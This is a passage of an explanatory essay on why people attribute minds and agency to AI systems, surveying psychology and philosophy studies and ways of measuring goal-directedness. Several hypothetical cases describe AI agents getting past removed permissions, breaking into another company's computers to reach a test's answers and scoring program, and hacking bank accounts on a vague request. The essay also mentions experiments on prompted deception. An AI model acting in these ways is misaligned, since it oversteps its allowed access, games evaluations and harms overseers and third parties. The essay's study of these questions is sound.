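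Nass and Youngme Moon reviewed this research in *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000) and argued that people treat computers as social actors out of habit, without considering whether the habit makes sense. Participants denied that a computer deserved politeness, and the researchers believed them. If Nass and Moon are right, someone can be polite to a machine without attributing feelings or intentions to it, so thanking a chatbot is poor evidence that a person thinks it has a mind.

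The habit may also weaken as people get used to a technology. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023), Evelien Heyselaar repeated one of the original experiments and found that participants no longer treated the computer as they would a person.

### Why an unpredictable machine seems to have a mind

The effect of these cues varies from person to person and from one occasion to another. In *On Seeing Human* (2007), the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that the strength of anthropomorphism depends on three factors.

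People see intentions in a machine partly because knowledge about people comes to mind easily. Everyone has a lifetime's experience of being a person, and knows far less about what it is like to be a dog or how a neural network works. So people start by reasoning about an animal or a machine as if it were human, and correct this if they know better and make the effort. They are more likely to start this way when a machine looks or sounds human. Engineers are better able to correct it because they know more about how the machine works.

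The wish for company is another factor. The theory predicts that lonely people will see more humanity in pets and gadgets, since these can partly stand in for friends. Miriam Weizenbaum explained the secretary's behavior in a similar way.

The remaining factor is the wish to understand and predict one's surroundings, which psychologists call effectance motivation. If a car starts every morning, its owner has no reason to wonder about its motives. If it starts on some cold mornings and not on others, she may decide that it dislikes Mondays. That belief gives her a way to predict when the car won't start, even if the prediction is wrong.

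In *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010), Waytz and colleagues tested whether unpredictability leads people to see a mind in a machine. In a survey, people whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to say that the computer seemed to have beliefs and desires. A faulty computer is annoying as well as unpredictable, so the survey couldn't show which mattered. The researchers therefore also gave people descriptions of gadgets and varied how predictable each gadget sounded. People attributed more of a mind to the gadgets when they sounded unpredictable. Brain scans showed that thinking about the unpredictable gadgets engaged some of the same processes as thinking about other people's minds.

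People also anthropomorphized more when the researchers gave them an incentive to predict correctly what something would do. In the last experiment, people who thought of something in human terms found it more predictable and easier to understand, which supports the idea that anthropomorphism satisfies the wish to predict. The experiment doesn't show that their predictions improved, and people can feel they understand something when they don't, as the experiments on zippers showed.

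These results connect opacity with perceived agency. Someone who can trace a system's output to causes they understand doesn't need to guess at its intentions. But opacity alone doesn't lead people to see intentions. Refrigerators are opaque to most of their owners, but they do the same thing every day, so people don't usually attribute intentions to them. An LLM is opaque and may also answer the same question differently when asked again. Assuming that it wants to be helpful gives its user at least some way to predict what it will do.

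### When a false alarm is the cheaper mistake

People might also see agents where there are none because failing to notice a real one used to be more dangerous. Mistaking a windblown bush for a predator wastes a little energy, but a person who overlooks a real predator may die. Freire and colleagues trace this argument to the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie and the psychologist Justin Barrett, who were trying to explain the origins of religion.

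The argument can be made exact. Let p be the probability that an agent is present. Treating the rustle as an agent is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its average cost is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Ignoring it has an average cost of p × C(miss). (For simplicity, correct decisions cost nothing.) Treating it as an agent is cheaper when

p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)].

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 9, running is the better choice when the chance of a predator is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Suppose a woman hears 100 rustles and 20 of them are predators. If she always runs, she makes 80 false alarms, for 80 units of harm. If she never runs, she makes 20 misses, for 180 units. She does better to run every time, even though she is wrong four times out of five. If only five of the rustles are predators, always running does 95 units of harm and never running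 does 45, so she should stay where she is.

The threshold for treating something as an agent depends on how harmful each kind of error would be, so it can also favor doubt. If a false alarm (seeing an agent where there is none) is nine times as bad as a miss (failing to recognize one), a person should treat something as an agent only when the probability is above 90%. With AI systems, either error can be the worse one. A false alarm could seriously harm someone who follows a chatbot's medical advice because it seems to care about her. A miss could seriously harm a manager who assumes that an AI agent will stop when it meets an obstacle, if the agent finds a way around it.

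The formula covers when to act as if there were an agent, not when to believe in one. The woman can run from the bush while thinking that it is probably the wind. The argument also shows only that a bias towards seeing agents could have been useful, not that people inherited one. Waytz and colleagues' results make sense without an inherited bias.

### Thinking without feeling

People can attribute some parts of a mind to a machine and deny it others. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked more than 2,000 people to compare pairs of characters, including a baby, a dog, a robot and God, on capacities such as feeling pain. The researchers then looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together, and found two dimensions.

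People judged minds by two sets of capacities. Experience includes hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, while agency includes planning, self-control and telling right from wrong. People thought that a baby had a lot of experience but little agency, and that God had the reverse. They thought the robot had some agency but hardly any experience. "Agency" here covers more than pursuing goals, so a person who thinks a robot can plan may still not consider it morally responsible.

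People's views of LLMs are similarly uneven. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 470 Americans without special knowledge of AI to rate from 1 to 7 how far LLMs have each of 40 capacities. The ratings fell into three groups instead of two. They averaged 4.60 for capacities the researchers called cognitive, 1.75 for emotional ones and 1.12 for physiological ones such as feeling tired.

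The "emotional" group also included having intentions, holding beliefs and having free will. In a second survey nine months later, five such capacities averaged only 2.19, compared with 5.22 for five cognitive ones such as remembering, reasoning and doing computations. So when asked directly, most people credit LLMs with the abilities needed for competence but hardly with intentions.

### A month with "Day"

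People may respond differently when talking to a chatbot than when filling in a survey about LLMs. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat with an LLM companion called "Day" for about a month and then interviewed them. On average, participants chatted for 3.4 hours over nine sessions. They knew that Day was a chatbot, but the researchers had instructed it to present itself as a human friend.

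The participants didn't know that Day had also been given goals. Before each session, one LLM read the participant's earlier conversations and wrote a psychological profile and a list of things to find out. A second LLM used these notes to write the replies, following one of two strategies. With the "vertical" strategy it kept asking about one topic even if the participant tried to avoid it, and with the "horizontal" strategy it got "bored" and changed the subject. The researchers changed the strategy for everyone on fixed dates, so 18 of the 22 participants encountered both. Some explained the change by supposing that Day was having an off day.

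Half of the participants said Day sometimes felt as if it "had its own agenda", mostly because of its constant questions. When one man tried to end a topic, Day replied that it was now invested in the story, which startled him because he didn't expect that from a tool. When a woman was venting, Day told her it was more curious about something else. She said this was what she meant by its having a mind of its own.

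When Day kept returning to the same topics, however, eight participants found it fake, more like a script than a partner. This fits the idea that a machine seems less like an agent the more predictable it is. But the researchers didn't set out to test predictability, and the repetition may have bothered people simply because it was boring.

Some participants behaved as if Day had feelings. A man who had been telling it that he liked eating pencils stopped because he felt he was being mean to someone, and a woman thought she had hurt its feelings and needed to make up for it. Others objected to its pretending to be human, including five who objected when it claimed to have done something physical, such as making coffee or eating lunch.

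The half who suspected an agenda were partly right, because Day had a list of goals for each conversation. The researchers' software had produced the list, and whether that makes the goals Day's own is a philosophical question that can't be settled from the interviews. The study had no comparison chatbot without hidden goals, so we can't tell how much the goals contributed to the impression of an agenda. The participants were mostly in their twenties and were recruited through personal contacts, so they are unlikely to be typical users.

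### An AI's sarcastic remark

Rao and colleagues tested whether people recognize an intention behind an AI system's words as they would if a person had said them. Suppose someone says that she ate fried chicken all day, and her companion answers, "You ate so healthily!" A human companion is probably being ironic, which requires intending something other than the literal meaning, but an AI system may just have misunderstood her.

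The researchers had 59 native Mandarin speakers read 80 short dialogues of this kind, half with an ironic reply and half with a literal one. They told 30 participants that both speakers were human and 29 that an AI companion had written the replies. Both groups read the same text. Afterwards, participants reread the dialogues and gave a reason for any reply that didn't fit its context.

| How participants explained the reply | Human companion | AI companion |
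|---|---|---|
| Irony | 28.1 | 21.9 |
| Misunderstanding | 5.9 | 15.7 |
| Politeness | 3.4 | 1.4 |

*Average number per participant, out of 40 ironic dialogues.*

Participants still most often explained the AI system's remarks as irony, but they chose misunderstanding almost three times as often as they did for a human's remarks. When they judged a remark ironic, they were about equally likely to consider it humorous or sarcastic, whether it came from the AI or a human. Rao and colleagues conclude that people take a partial intentional stance towards AI, treating some of its remarks as deliberate but suspecting a mistake more readily than they would with a human.

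This might have more to do with expected competence than with intentions. A human friend who misunderstands a remark about fried chicken still has intentions, and participants may have thought an AI system meant what it said but wasn't clever enough to be ironic. The researchers also scripted the dialogues as other people's conversations, so the participants never spoke to the AI system themselves.

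Rao and colleagues recorded participants' electrical brain activity as they read the key word, such as "healthily". An ironic word normally produces a more positive signal than the same word used literally. Between 450 and 900 milliseconds after the word appeared, this difference was 0.62 microvolts when participants thought a human had written the reply and 0.35 when they thought an AI system had. The researchers associate this late signal with rejecting the literal meaning and finding the intended one. They infer that people put less effort into looking for an intention behind the AI system's words. A difference at 150 to 300 milliseconds was also smaller for the AI system, but the difference between these two periods was about the same for both.

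The brain results are hard to interpret. Among participants who read the AI dialogues, those who considered AI more trustworthy showed a smaller late signal. If a smaller signal means that people attribute less intention, then those who trusted AI more attributed less intention to it, which would be odd. Rao and colleagues suggest instead that trust made the irony easier to understand. They take a smaller signal to mean less search for an intention in one comparison and an easier search in the other. Both may be true, but we can't distinguish them from the signal alone, so participants' own explanations are the better evidence for a partial stance. The researchers did not preregister their predictions.

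An earlier, pre-LLM study found that people rated a computer's irony about as intentional as a human's. Rao and colleagues suggest that people responded to simple programs out of habit but think harder about what a more humanlike program means. Differences in language and method between the studies could also explain the contrast.

### Describing an LLM as a companion

People learn about AI from news and advertising as well as from using it, and critics worry that describing AI as humanlike misleads them. The results of two large experiments seem to conflict on whether such descriptions have any effect.

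Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 470 participants to watch one of three videos or none, then asked them about mental capacities. Each video lasted less than five minutes and contained the same basic facts about how LLMs learn from data. The rest of each video matched a different one of Dennett's three stances. One explained the mechanism that produces text, another described what LLMs are good for as tools, and the third presented them as potential companions with intentions of their own.

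People who watched the companion video gave LLMs an average rating of 2.76 out of 7 across all 40 capacities, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. They rated both cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62) higher. The difference remained without the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers weren't just repeating what they had heard. The machine and tool videos didn't lower ratings compared with no video.

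The second experiment, with 604 new participants, produced a similar effect and also measured reliance. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of an LLM called Theta, whose answers the researchers had prepared. Half of the answers contradicted themselves, for example by saying that people can dive at a sunken city and then that the authorities have banned diving there. On average, participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the video they had seen did not significantly affect this rate.

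The machine video made people more responsive to contradictions. Its viewers agreed with 57% of Theta's inconsistent answers, compared with an average of 62% across all four groups. Half of the inconsistent answers were correct, however, so relying on them less was not always appropriate. The video also did not help people catch wrong answers that were consistent.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views of it. The researchers edited news stories and other explanatory articles about LLMs or recommendation systems into two versions. Where one version said that nobody fully understands how LLMs think and make decisions, the other said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading seven or eight pages in one of the versions, participants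 gave their views on who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, whether safety testing works and whether it is good for society. The researchers had 815 participants after excluding people who did badly on a reading test.

They compared the two versions using Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the results are under one hypothesis than another. With both technologies combined, the evidence favored no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. For LLMs alone, the evidence favored no effect on seven measures, was inconclusive on five, and weakly suggested an effect on one, which was about whether AI will be as good as human teachers.

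Another 97 participants read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. A single reading session worsened their opinion of AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favor of a change. They also became less confident in safety testing, but the evidence for this is weaker because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading.

Both sets of results can be right because the experiments changed different things. Chen and colleagues' companion video introduced the idea that an LLM could be a social partner with intentions, while Hou and colleagues changed only the wording of the same information. Their results for the articles about catastrophe also suggest that content matters more than wording.

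The experiments also measured different opinions. Someone can come to think that an LLM is slightly better at understanding feelings without changing her mind about whether a company should pay for the LLM's mistakes. The companion video moved the average by only about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and even in Chen and colleagues' experiment it didn't make people rely more on Theta. A change this small in beliefs about an LLM's mind may not affect opinions about jobs or regulation.

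Neither experiment shows whether humanlike wording alone changes which mental capacities people attribute to LLMs. Researchers could test this by giving Hou and colleagues' articles to new readers and asking them Chen and colleagues' 40 questions. Both experiments also measured only immediate effects, but every week people read about AI systems that "think" and "decide".

### Whether knowing how it works stops the attribution

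Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program, and Nass's participants knew that a computer has no feelings to hurt. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) argue in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* that an LLM can give people a strong sense of connection even when they know it is artificial. People who watched Chen and colleagues' machine video, which explained how LLMs produce text, attributed about as much of a mind to LLMs as people who watched no video.

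At the end of their interviews, Yun and colleagues showed participants the profile that Day's software had written about them, along with its goals and strategy. All 22 saw their conversations differently afterwards, but participants continued to say that Day "wanted depth" or "decided to move on", and 16 still thought that it had adapted to them. The researchers call it pragmatic anthropomorphism when people treat a chatbot as a social partner while knowing what it is.

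Such language doesn't reveal much about what the participants believed. Someone can say that her car wants an oil change without thinking that it has desires. The researchers also asked for these reactions during the same interview, so participants had little time to get used to what they had learned. Day did change its replies in response to what people wrote, so participants were partly right to credit it with adapting.

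The reveal did change some explanations. One participant had thought that Day learned from their reactions to avoid deep topics, then realized that its horizontal strategy never went deep with anyone. Half of the participants reconsidered similar episodes. They now had a rule that explained Day's behavior and let them predict it, so they no longer needed to suppose that it had learned from their reactions. A general fact about LLMs, such as that they predict the next word, gives people no such rule. If people see intentions partly because they want to predict what a machine will do, knowledge of the machine should weaken that impression most when it helps them make those predictions.

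Not everyone wants that knowledge. One participant said that it doesn't matter how Day works, just as nobody needs to understand a vacuum cleaner to use it. Another would rather not have known about the strategies, because he would keep looking for them in the conversation.

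## When treating a competent system as an agent is a mistake

People can see intentions in a machine for reasons that have little to do with the machine, such as loneliness or the wish to predict it. Their belief can still be true, so finding out whether it is a mistake requires looking at the system as well as the people who use it.

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how to tell when treating a competent system as an agent is a mistake, partly because they mean different things by agency. Some ask whether the system pursues goals (agency in the thin sense), while others ask whether people can hold it to account (agency in the thick sense).

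### Dennett's warning about clueless machines

Dennett thought it reasonable to treat a chess program as wanting to win, because this helps people predict its moves. But he also warned, in *The Singularity* (2015), of "clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence." It seems odd to call a machine clueless if it is reasonable to treat it as knowing and wanting things.

The two views are compatible because the intentional stance is justified only where its predictions succeed. If a driver treats her navigation app as knowing the roads and wanting to get her home, she will correctly predict that it will find another route when she misses a turn. But she extends the stance too far if she also assumes that the app cares about her safety and will therefore avoid flooded roads, because it may route her onto one.

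Dennett expected people to make this mistake often. He thought the public would assume that any black box with impressive results was an intelligent agent much like a human being, and would then trust it with jobs it wasn't designed to do. But he didn't object to relying on machines in general, and he thought doctors would be morally obliged to use a diagnostic system that proved better than human experts, whether or not it could think.

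Dennett was writing several years before ChatGPT, mostly about systems built for one kind of job. The limits of an LLM's competence are harder to identify because it accepts any request. The meaning of "clueless" is also harder to pin down when applied to an LLM. By Dennett's definition, anything that the intentional stance predicts well over a wide range is an intentional system. To call such a system clueless, he would have to point to important cases where those predictions fail. If they stopped failing, he could not defend the label by appealing to a hidden fact about the machine.

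### What success with language shows

Other philosophers think it is a mistake to credit an LLM with beliefs, even if doing so helps people predict it. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini attribute this position to Murray Shanahan and Luciano Floridi in *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models*. On this view, LLMs lack the faculties that would justify calling their outputs thinking, knowing or understanding. Floridi regards what they do as sophisticated statistical auto-completion. Both philosophers also warn against describing AI systems in terms borrowed from the study of minds.

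When a person says that Paris is the capital of France, we assume she believes it, because that is usually why people say such things. An LLM is trained to continue text the way people do, so it could produce the same sentence because "Paris" usually comes next, without believing anything. If so, the argument goes, its success does not show that it has beliefs or intends to inform anyone.

Ferrario and colleagues describe a similar error among humans. A school asks its insect expert to teach the history of music. He is an amateur clarinetist who read a few books over the summer, but he doesn't know the subject. He speaks confidently, and his students come to see him as an expert. Ferrario and colleagues think users make the same kind of mistake about chatbots that take on social roles. They argue that joining in the role play misleads people, whereas Shanahan and two co-authors had suggested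 that thinking of a chatbot as playing a role would protect people from anthropomorphism.

The students could find out how much their teacher knows by asking him about something that wasn't in his summer reading. Similarly, the argument from auto-completion shows that fluent answers are weak evidence of belief, not that an LLM has no beliefs. It was trained to predict text, which leaves open what it had to learn to do so.

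*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) cites the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that an accurate picture of the world would help an LLM predict text, so training might produce internal states that work like beliefs. For example, an LLM could better complete a description of the journey from Prague to Toronto if it had something like a map. List also cites a study that found representations of space and time inside LLMs.

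A map inside a network isn't necessarily a belief, since the network may contain information that it doesn't use. An LLM that gives different answers when someone rewords a question also seems to lack a stable belief about it. Whether AI systems have beliefs seems to be largely an empirical question, as Levinstein and Herrmann hold. Neither the training objective nor the quality of the answers can settle it.

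### Two descriptions of one system

List argues that describing an AI system as a program multiplying numbers doesn't rule out describing it as an agent that is trying to do something. A biologist could describe a voter entirely in terms of cells and electrical signals, and the voter would still want her party to win. Likewise, an engineer can describe a computer as current flowing through chips or as running a spreadsheet that adds up a column, and both descriptions are true.

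This answers the critic but gives no reason to think that any particular system is an agent. A thermostat also has parts, so the same argument could equally be used to defend the claim that it wants the room to be warm. List therefore needs a way to decide when it is correct to describe a system in terms of goals.

List departs from Dennett by treating the success of the intentional stance as evidence of agency, not as its definition. He compares it to a driving licence, which is evidence that someone can drive but doesn't make them able to, so a person might have a licence and be unable to drive. On this view, people could successfully predict a machine's behaviour by treating it as an agent and still be wrong that it is one.

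List's paper is about free will, which he thinks requires intentional agency, alternative courses of action and control over which one the agent takes. He would attribute free will to a system only if viewing it as making choices explains its behavior clearly better than any other description. He thinks a chess computer fails this test, because one can describe it as following a rule that leads from each position to the next. He admits in a footnote that stating the rule may require mentioning what the program maximizes, in which case the description still includes the goal.

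List also suggests that an AI system could qualify as an agent if it is too complex for people to explain in any other way. This is the weakest part of his argument, because complexity alone is not evidence of agency. Nobody can calculate a hurricane's path molecule by molecule, but forecasters predict it from air pressure and sea temperature, without attributing goals to the hurricane.

An LLM that apologizes whenever a user objects may be trying to please the user, or it may have learned that apologies usually follow complaints. Both explanations leave out the individual calculations, but only the first attributes a goal to the LLM. One could compare them using a case where the user has said she wants the LLM to defend correct answers. If it still apologizes for a correct answer when she objects, it seems less likely that it is trying to please her.

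### Agency as something people grant

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, think it is a mistake to look for agency inside a system. They argue that agency is a status people give to others when they hold them to account. They base this on work by the linguistic anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who describe agency in terms of flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means being able to control one's behavior, plan it, and anticipate how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame the agent and that it has rights and duties.

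Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s. All six included control over behavior, but only one included any part of accountability. They conclude that the field has been talking about agents without agency. They argue that it makes no sense to say AI models are becoming "more agentic", and that companies could use such talk to shift blame onto their products.

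Timaite and Castelle suggest asking people who use AI agents whether they would blame one for a failure, expect it to answer for what it did, or give it a gift and expect one in return. If these questions sound absurd, people haven't granted the system agency. They could do so in future, within limits. Timaite and Castelle see an early example in California, which has both granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars.

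This is a plausible account of agency in the thick sense, but people often need to know whether a system has agency in the thin sense. When a state revokes a car's permit, it doesn't change the car's software or how the car would react to a pedestrian. A manager who would never give an AI agent a present still needs to predict whether it will look for another way to finish a task when she blocks the usual one.

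Timaite and Castelle's account also makes it hard to say how anyone could be wrong about agency. They say that LLMs are agents only for researchers who treat them as agents, yet they clearly think those researchers are making a mistake.

Their criticism of experiments on AI deception is more specific. Researchers sometimes tell a model it has a goal that requires deceiving someone, then study the deceptive text it produces. Timaite and Castelle object that these researchers assume the model is an agent before the experiment begins. They are right that such an experiment can't show that the model had a goal of its own, because the prompt supplied one. But it can show that the model can work out how to deceive someone when given a reason to, which users may need to know.

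### Comparing an agent with a device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses a calculation to choose between describing a system as a device and describing it as an agent. The test case is a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. As a device, the triangle reacts to its last move and whatever is directly in front of it, for example by turning at a wall. As an agent, it tries to reach one of the balloons and usually takes the best available step.

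A program calculated how probable the triangle's moves would be under each hypothesis, then applied Bayes' rule:

P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)]

This version of the rule assumes that the two hypotheses were equally likely to begin with.

The program classified the triangle as a device when it ran in circles. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the program calculated odds of over 900 to 1 that it was an agent. It also classified the triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, because that balloon was hard to reach by reacting to walls. For random moves, the program calculated a 92% probability that the triangle was a device, but only because the device hypothesis explained the moves slightly less badly than the agent hypothesis did.

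The result depends on which goals the program considers. The program classified a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device. Someone might say that the triangle wanted to avoid walls, but the only goal the program considered was reaching a balloon. The test therefore showed only that no balloon explained the triangle's path, not that the triangle had no goal. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) also notes that the method had been tested only in small gridworlds.

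A person can reason in the same way about an AI agent. Suppose a manager wonders whether the agent will pursue its task past obstacles or only repeat steps that usually work. She starts by thinking the second is four times as likely, so the odds that it pursues the task are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. She removes a permission it needs, and it finds another way to finish. She judges this three times as likely if it pursues the task as if it only repeats steps. She then tries two different obstacles, with the same result each time.

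odds = 1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/4

The odds are now 27 to 4 that the system pursues the task, which is a probability of 27/31, or about 87%.

This calculation assumes that the three observations are independent once one knows which hypothesis is true. If the system used the same trick to get past every obstacle, the second and third successes might add no evidence, and the probability would be only 3/7, or 43%. The result also depends on the starting odds, and if the manager had started with even odds, as Orseau and colleagues did, she would have ended at 96%.

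The manager also assumed that there were only two possibilities. But the developers may have written a rule that makes the software try an alternative whenever a command fails, which would explain the results as well as a goal would. If she had assigned this rule one of the four parts against agency, the odds for the goal, the rule and everything else would be 27 to 27 to 3, and the probability that the system pursues the task would be only 47%.

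The figure of three is especially hard to justify for an LLM. An LLM learns from a huge amount of text in which people get around obstacles, so it may produce similar solutions whether or not anything in the network represents the goal. If the observations are equally likely under both hypotheses, the manager should stay at 20% however many she makes.

### Changing what an action does

Sometimes a system does, by accident, exactly what an agent would do. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that is just the right size to block a pipe. The rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider, whereas the paper defines agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions affected the world differently.

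One of their examples is a mouse on ice that can go left or right. It ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side 25% of the time. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right and a 10% chance that it is on the left. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it goes left.

Now suppose the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slips to the other side 75% of the time. It should then go left to end up on the right. A mouse that wants the cheese and has learned about the ice will change direction, but one that simply turns right every time will not. Before the change, both went right, so nobody could have told them apart by watching them.

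The test works only if the system knows about the change. If the mouse keeps going right, it may not want the cheese, or it may not have noticed that the ice is different. Someone testing an AI system would also need to rule out ignorance before concluding that it has no goal.

Kenton and colleagues apply their definition to the thermostat. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on in a cold room, so it is not an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The researchers say the same about most systems trained by trial and error. The training process would have produced a different system in a different environment, but the finished system usually can't adapt.

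An LLM's weights are also fixed after training, but its output depends on its input text, which can describe a change. If a programmer tells an AI agent that the "save" command now deletes files, the agent may stop using it. An LLM could therefore pass a version of this test that a thermostat fails. Passing would be evidence that it pursues the goal being tested, but not that people can hold it accountable.

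### Scoring goal-directedness

Later researchers have tried to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a method that can be pictured as comparing a real mouse with a range of imaginary ones, from a mouse that wanders at random to one that always takes the best route to the cheese. The method finds the imaginary mouse that best predicts the real one's behavior. The real mouse gets a low score if random wandering predicts its behavior about as well as this best match does.

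*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its path fits all of these goals. The paper also considers two mice that watch each other while looking for the same cheese. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether this is a bluff, which depends on what the first mouse expects the second to do. Calculating the best strategy quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible decisions grows.

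Rajcic and Søgaard are right that behavior is always consistent with more than one goal. But a researcher can still rule some goals out, for example by offering the mouse bread to see whether it accepts any food. Choosing which goal to test doesn't make the score arbitrary either, because the mouse's behavior still determines the score, which may be lower than the researcher expected. As Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge, the difficulty of calculating a goal's influence does not show that the goal is absent.

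A low score might also mean that a system lacks ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by asking how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Their measure is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best possible result − random result),

where "best possible" means the best that this particular model could do with its abilities.

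In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower by choosing two blocks. Each measurement of a block was slightly wrong, but models could repeat it as often as they liked to get a better estimate. A separate test of how accurately each model could measure a block was used to estimate how tall a tower it could build. If choosing blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, and a model could reach 17 cm but only reaches 16, its goal-directedness is 0.5.

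The researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025. Most scored below 1 on some tasks, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat.

These results show a practical difference between competence and agency. Someone who has seen a model measure one block carefully may wrongly expect it to take the same care when measuring is part of a larger job. Everitt and colleagues describe this as a lack of motivation, but the same score could result from a model being bad at combining its skills. The prompts supplied the goals, so the experiment didn't test whether the models had any of their own. Newer models may score quite differently.

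A high score isn't always better. Many ethical principles require people to pursue goals only partially. For example, someone should make money, but not by fraud. A system that uses every available means to finish a task may use some that its user would have forbidden.

### Failing to recognize an agent

People can also be harmed by a system that pursues a goal without looking like an agent. Crook argues in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* that the features people use to recognize agents differ from those that make agents hard to deal with. People notice a body, or movement that starts by itself. But an agent can be hard to deal with because it learns quickly and adapts its behavior to reach its goal, and these abilities are less visible.

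A runner who meets a growling dog can see that it might interfere with her plans, so she slows down or takes another path. A video recommendation system has no body and only responds when she opens the app. But its developers may have trained it to maximize how long she watches, and it can learn from her behavior which videos keep her watching. If she planned to go to bed at eleven, she may still be watching at midnight without having felt that anything was working against her.

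Crook calls a system adversarial if it behaves as though it were maximizing something that depends on people acting against their own considered goals, even if it has no information about those goals. A recommendation system is adversarial in this sense when what it appears to maximize depends on viewing that people would rather have avoided. Three hours of viewing doesn't always meet that condition, since someone with a free evening may be happy to watch for that long.

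Crook also claims that people who recognized such systems as agents would be more careful and so come to less harm. He admits that the evidence is only suggestive. It comes from studies in which people responded differently to a system depending on how researchers described it, but they did not show that recognizing a system as an agent reduces overuse.

There is also reason to doubt that it would. Some people who chatted with "Day" for a month treated it as having feelings and tried not to hurt them, which isn't the same as being on guard. And people can be wary of a slot machine without thinking it has a mind. A notice that an app is designed to keep people watching might therefore help more than a notice that it is an agent. Crook favors clear cues about agency, but only if experiments show they work.

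He doesn't deny that people also attribute too much agency to AI systems. The same person could make both mistakes in one evening by believing a chatbot cares about her and then treating a video feed as a neutral list.

### Explaining a break-in by its motives

Investigators may find it useful to describe AI systems in terms of motives. Suppose, for example, that a developer gives a group of AI agents a cybersecurity test, and they break into another company's computers, which hold both the answers and the scoring program. The investigators conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scoring worked and were less interested in stealing the answers.

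A list of the agents' commands would show what they did, but the two possible motives lead to different predictions. Agents that want the answers should look for files that contain them and have little reason to continue once they find them. If the agents want to understand the scoring instead, they should look for the program that calculates the scores, and might keep looking even if they already have the answers. The motives also suggest different precautions, because hiding the answers more carefully would do little to stop agents that want to understand the scoring.

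The investigators' explanation would not establish whether the agents had a stable goal that would lead them to act similarly elsewhere. Training may instead have rewarded whatever raised their scores, and so produced a habit of examining anything connected with scoring. To distinguish the two, investigators could use Kenton and colleagues' test in a sealed copy of the environment. They could make it clear to the agents that a break-in would reveal nothing about the scoring, and see whether the agents still attempted one. Because the agents acted as a group, investigators would also have to check whether each agent behaved as though it had this motive or some were following others.

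Timaite and Castelle would probably object to looking for motives here, since people had already given the agents a task and called them agents. But the developer would still need to predict what such systems will do, and attributing the wrong motives to them would lead to wrong predictions. Even a correct account of their motives would not show that the agents are to blame. The developer's staff chose the task and the safeguards, and describing only what the agents wanted leaves out those choices.

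## How seeing an agent changes blame, forgiveness and trust

Investigators can describe what an AI system was trying to do without blaming it, but the people it has harmed may find this harder. A customer who loses money because of an AI system will ask whose fault it was, and her answer may depend on whether she thinks the system chose to take the money. Seeing the system as an agent might also make her more willing to excuse its errors or to trust it.

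### A harmless request and a hacked bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with British and American participants about a fictional crime. In the basic story, a man named Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly." He says nothing about breaking the law. The system considers its options and decides to hack into hundreds of bank accounts, which costs the bank and its clients millions of dollars.

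Participants rated Henry and the AI system separately, from 0 to 100, on how much each had caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how far each could have foreseen them. They also judged how likely the losses would have been without each one's contribution. A low rating here means they thought the contribution mattered a lot. The first experiment had 50 participants.

| Judgment | AI system | Henry |
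|---|---|---|
| Cause | 80.4 | 42.2 |
| Blame | 78.4 | 45.0 |
| Foreseeability | 67.9 | 38.1 |
| Likelihood of the losses without this contribution | 16.1 | 38.3 |

The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI system decided for itself. In one version, Henry told it to hack the bank, and it only worked out how to get in. Another version repeated the basic story. In the last, Henry only mentioned wanting money for a political campaign, and the system concluded that money would increase its own influence on society.

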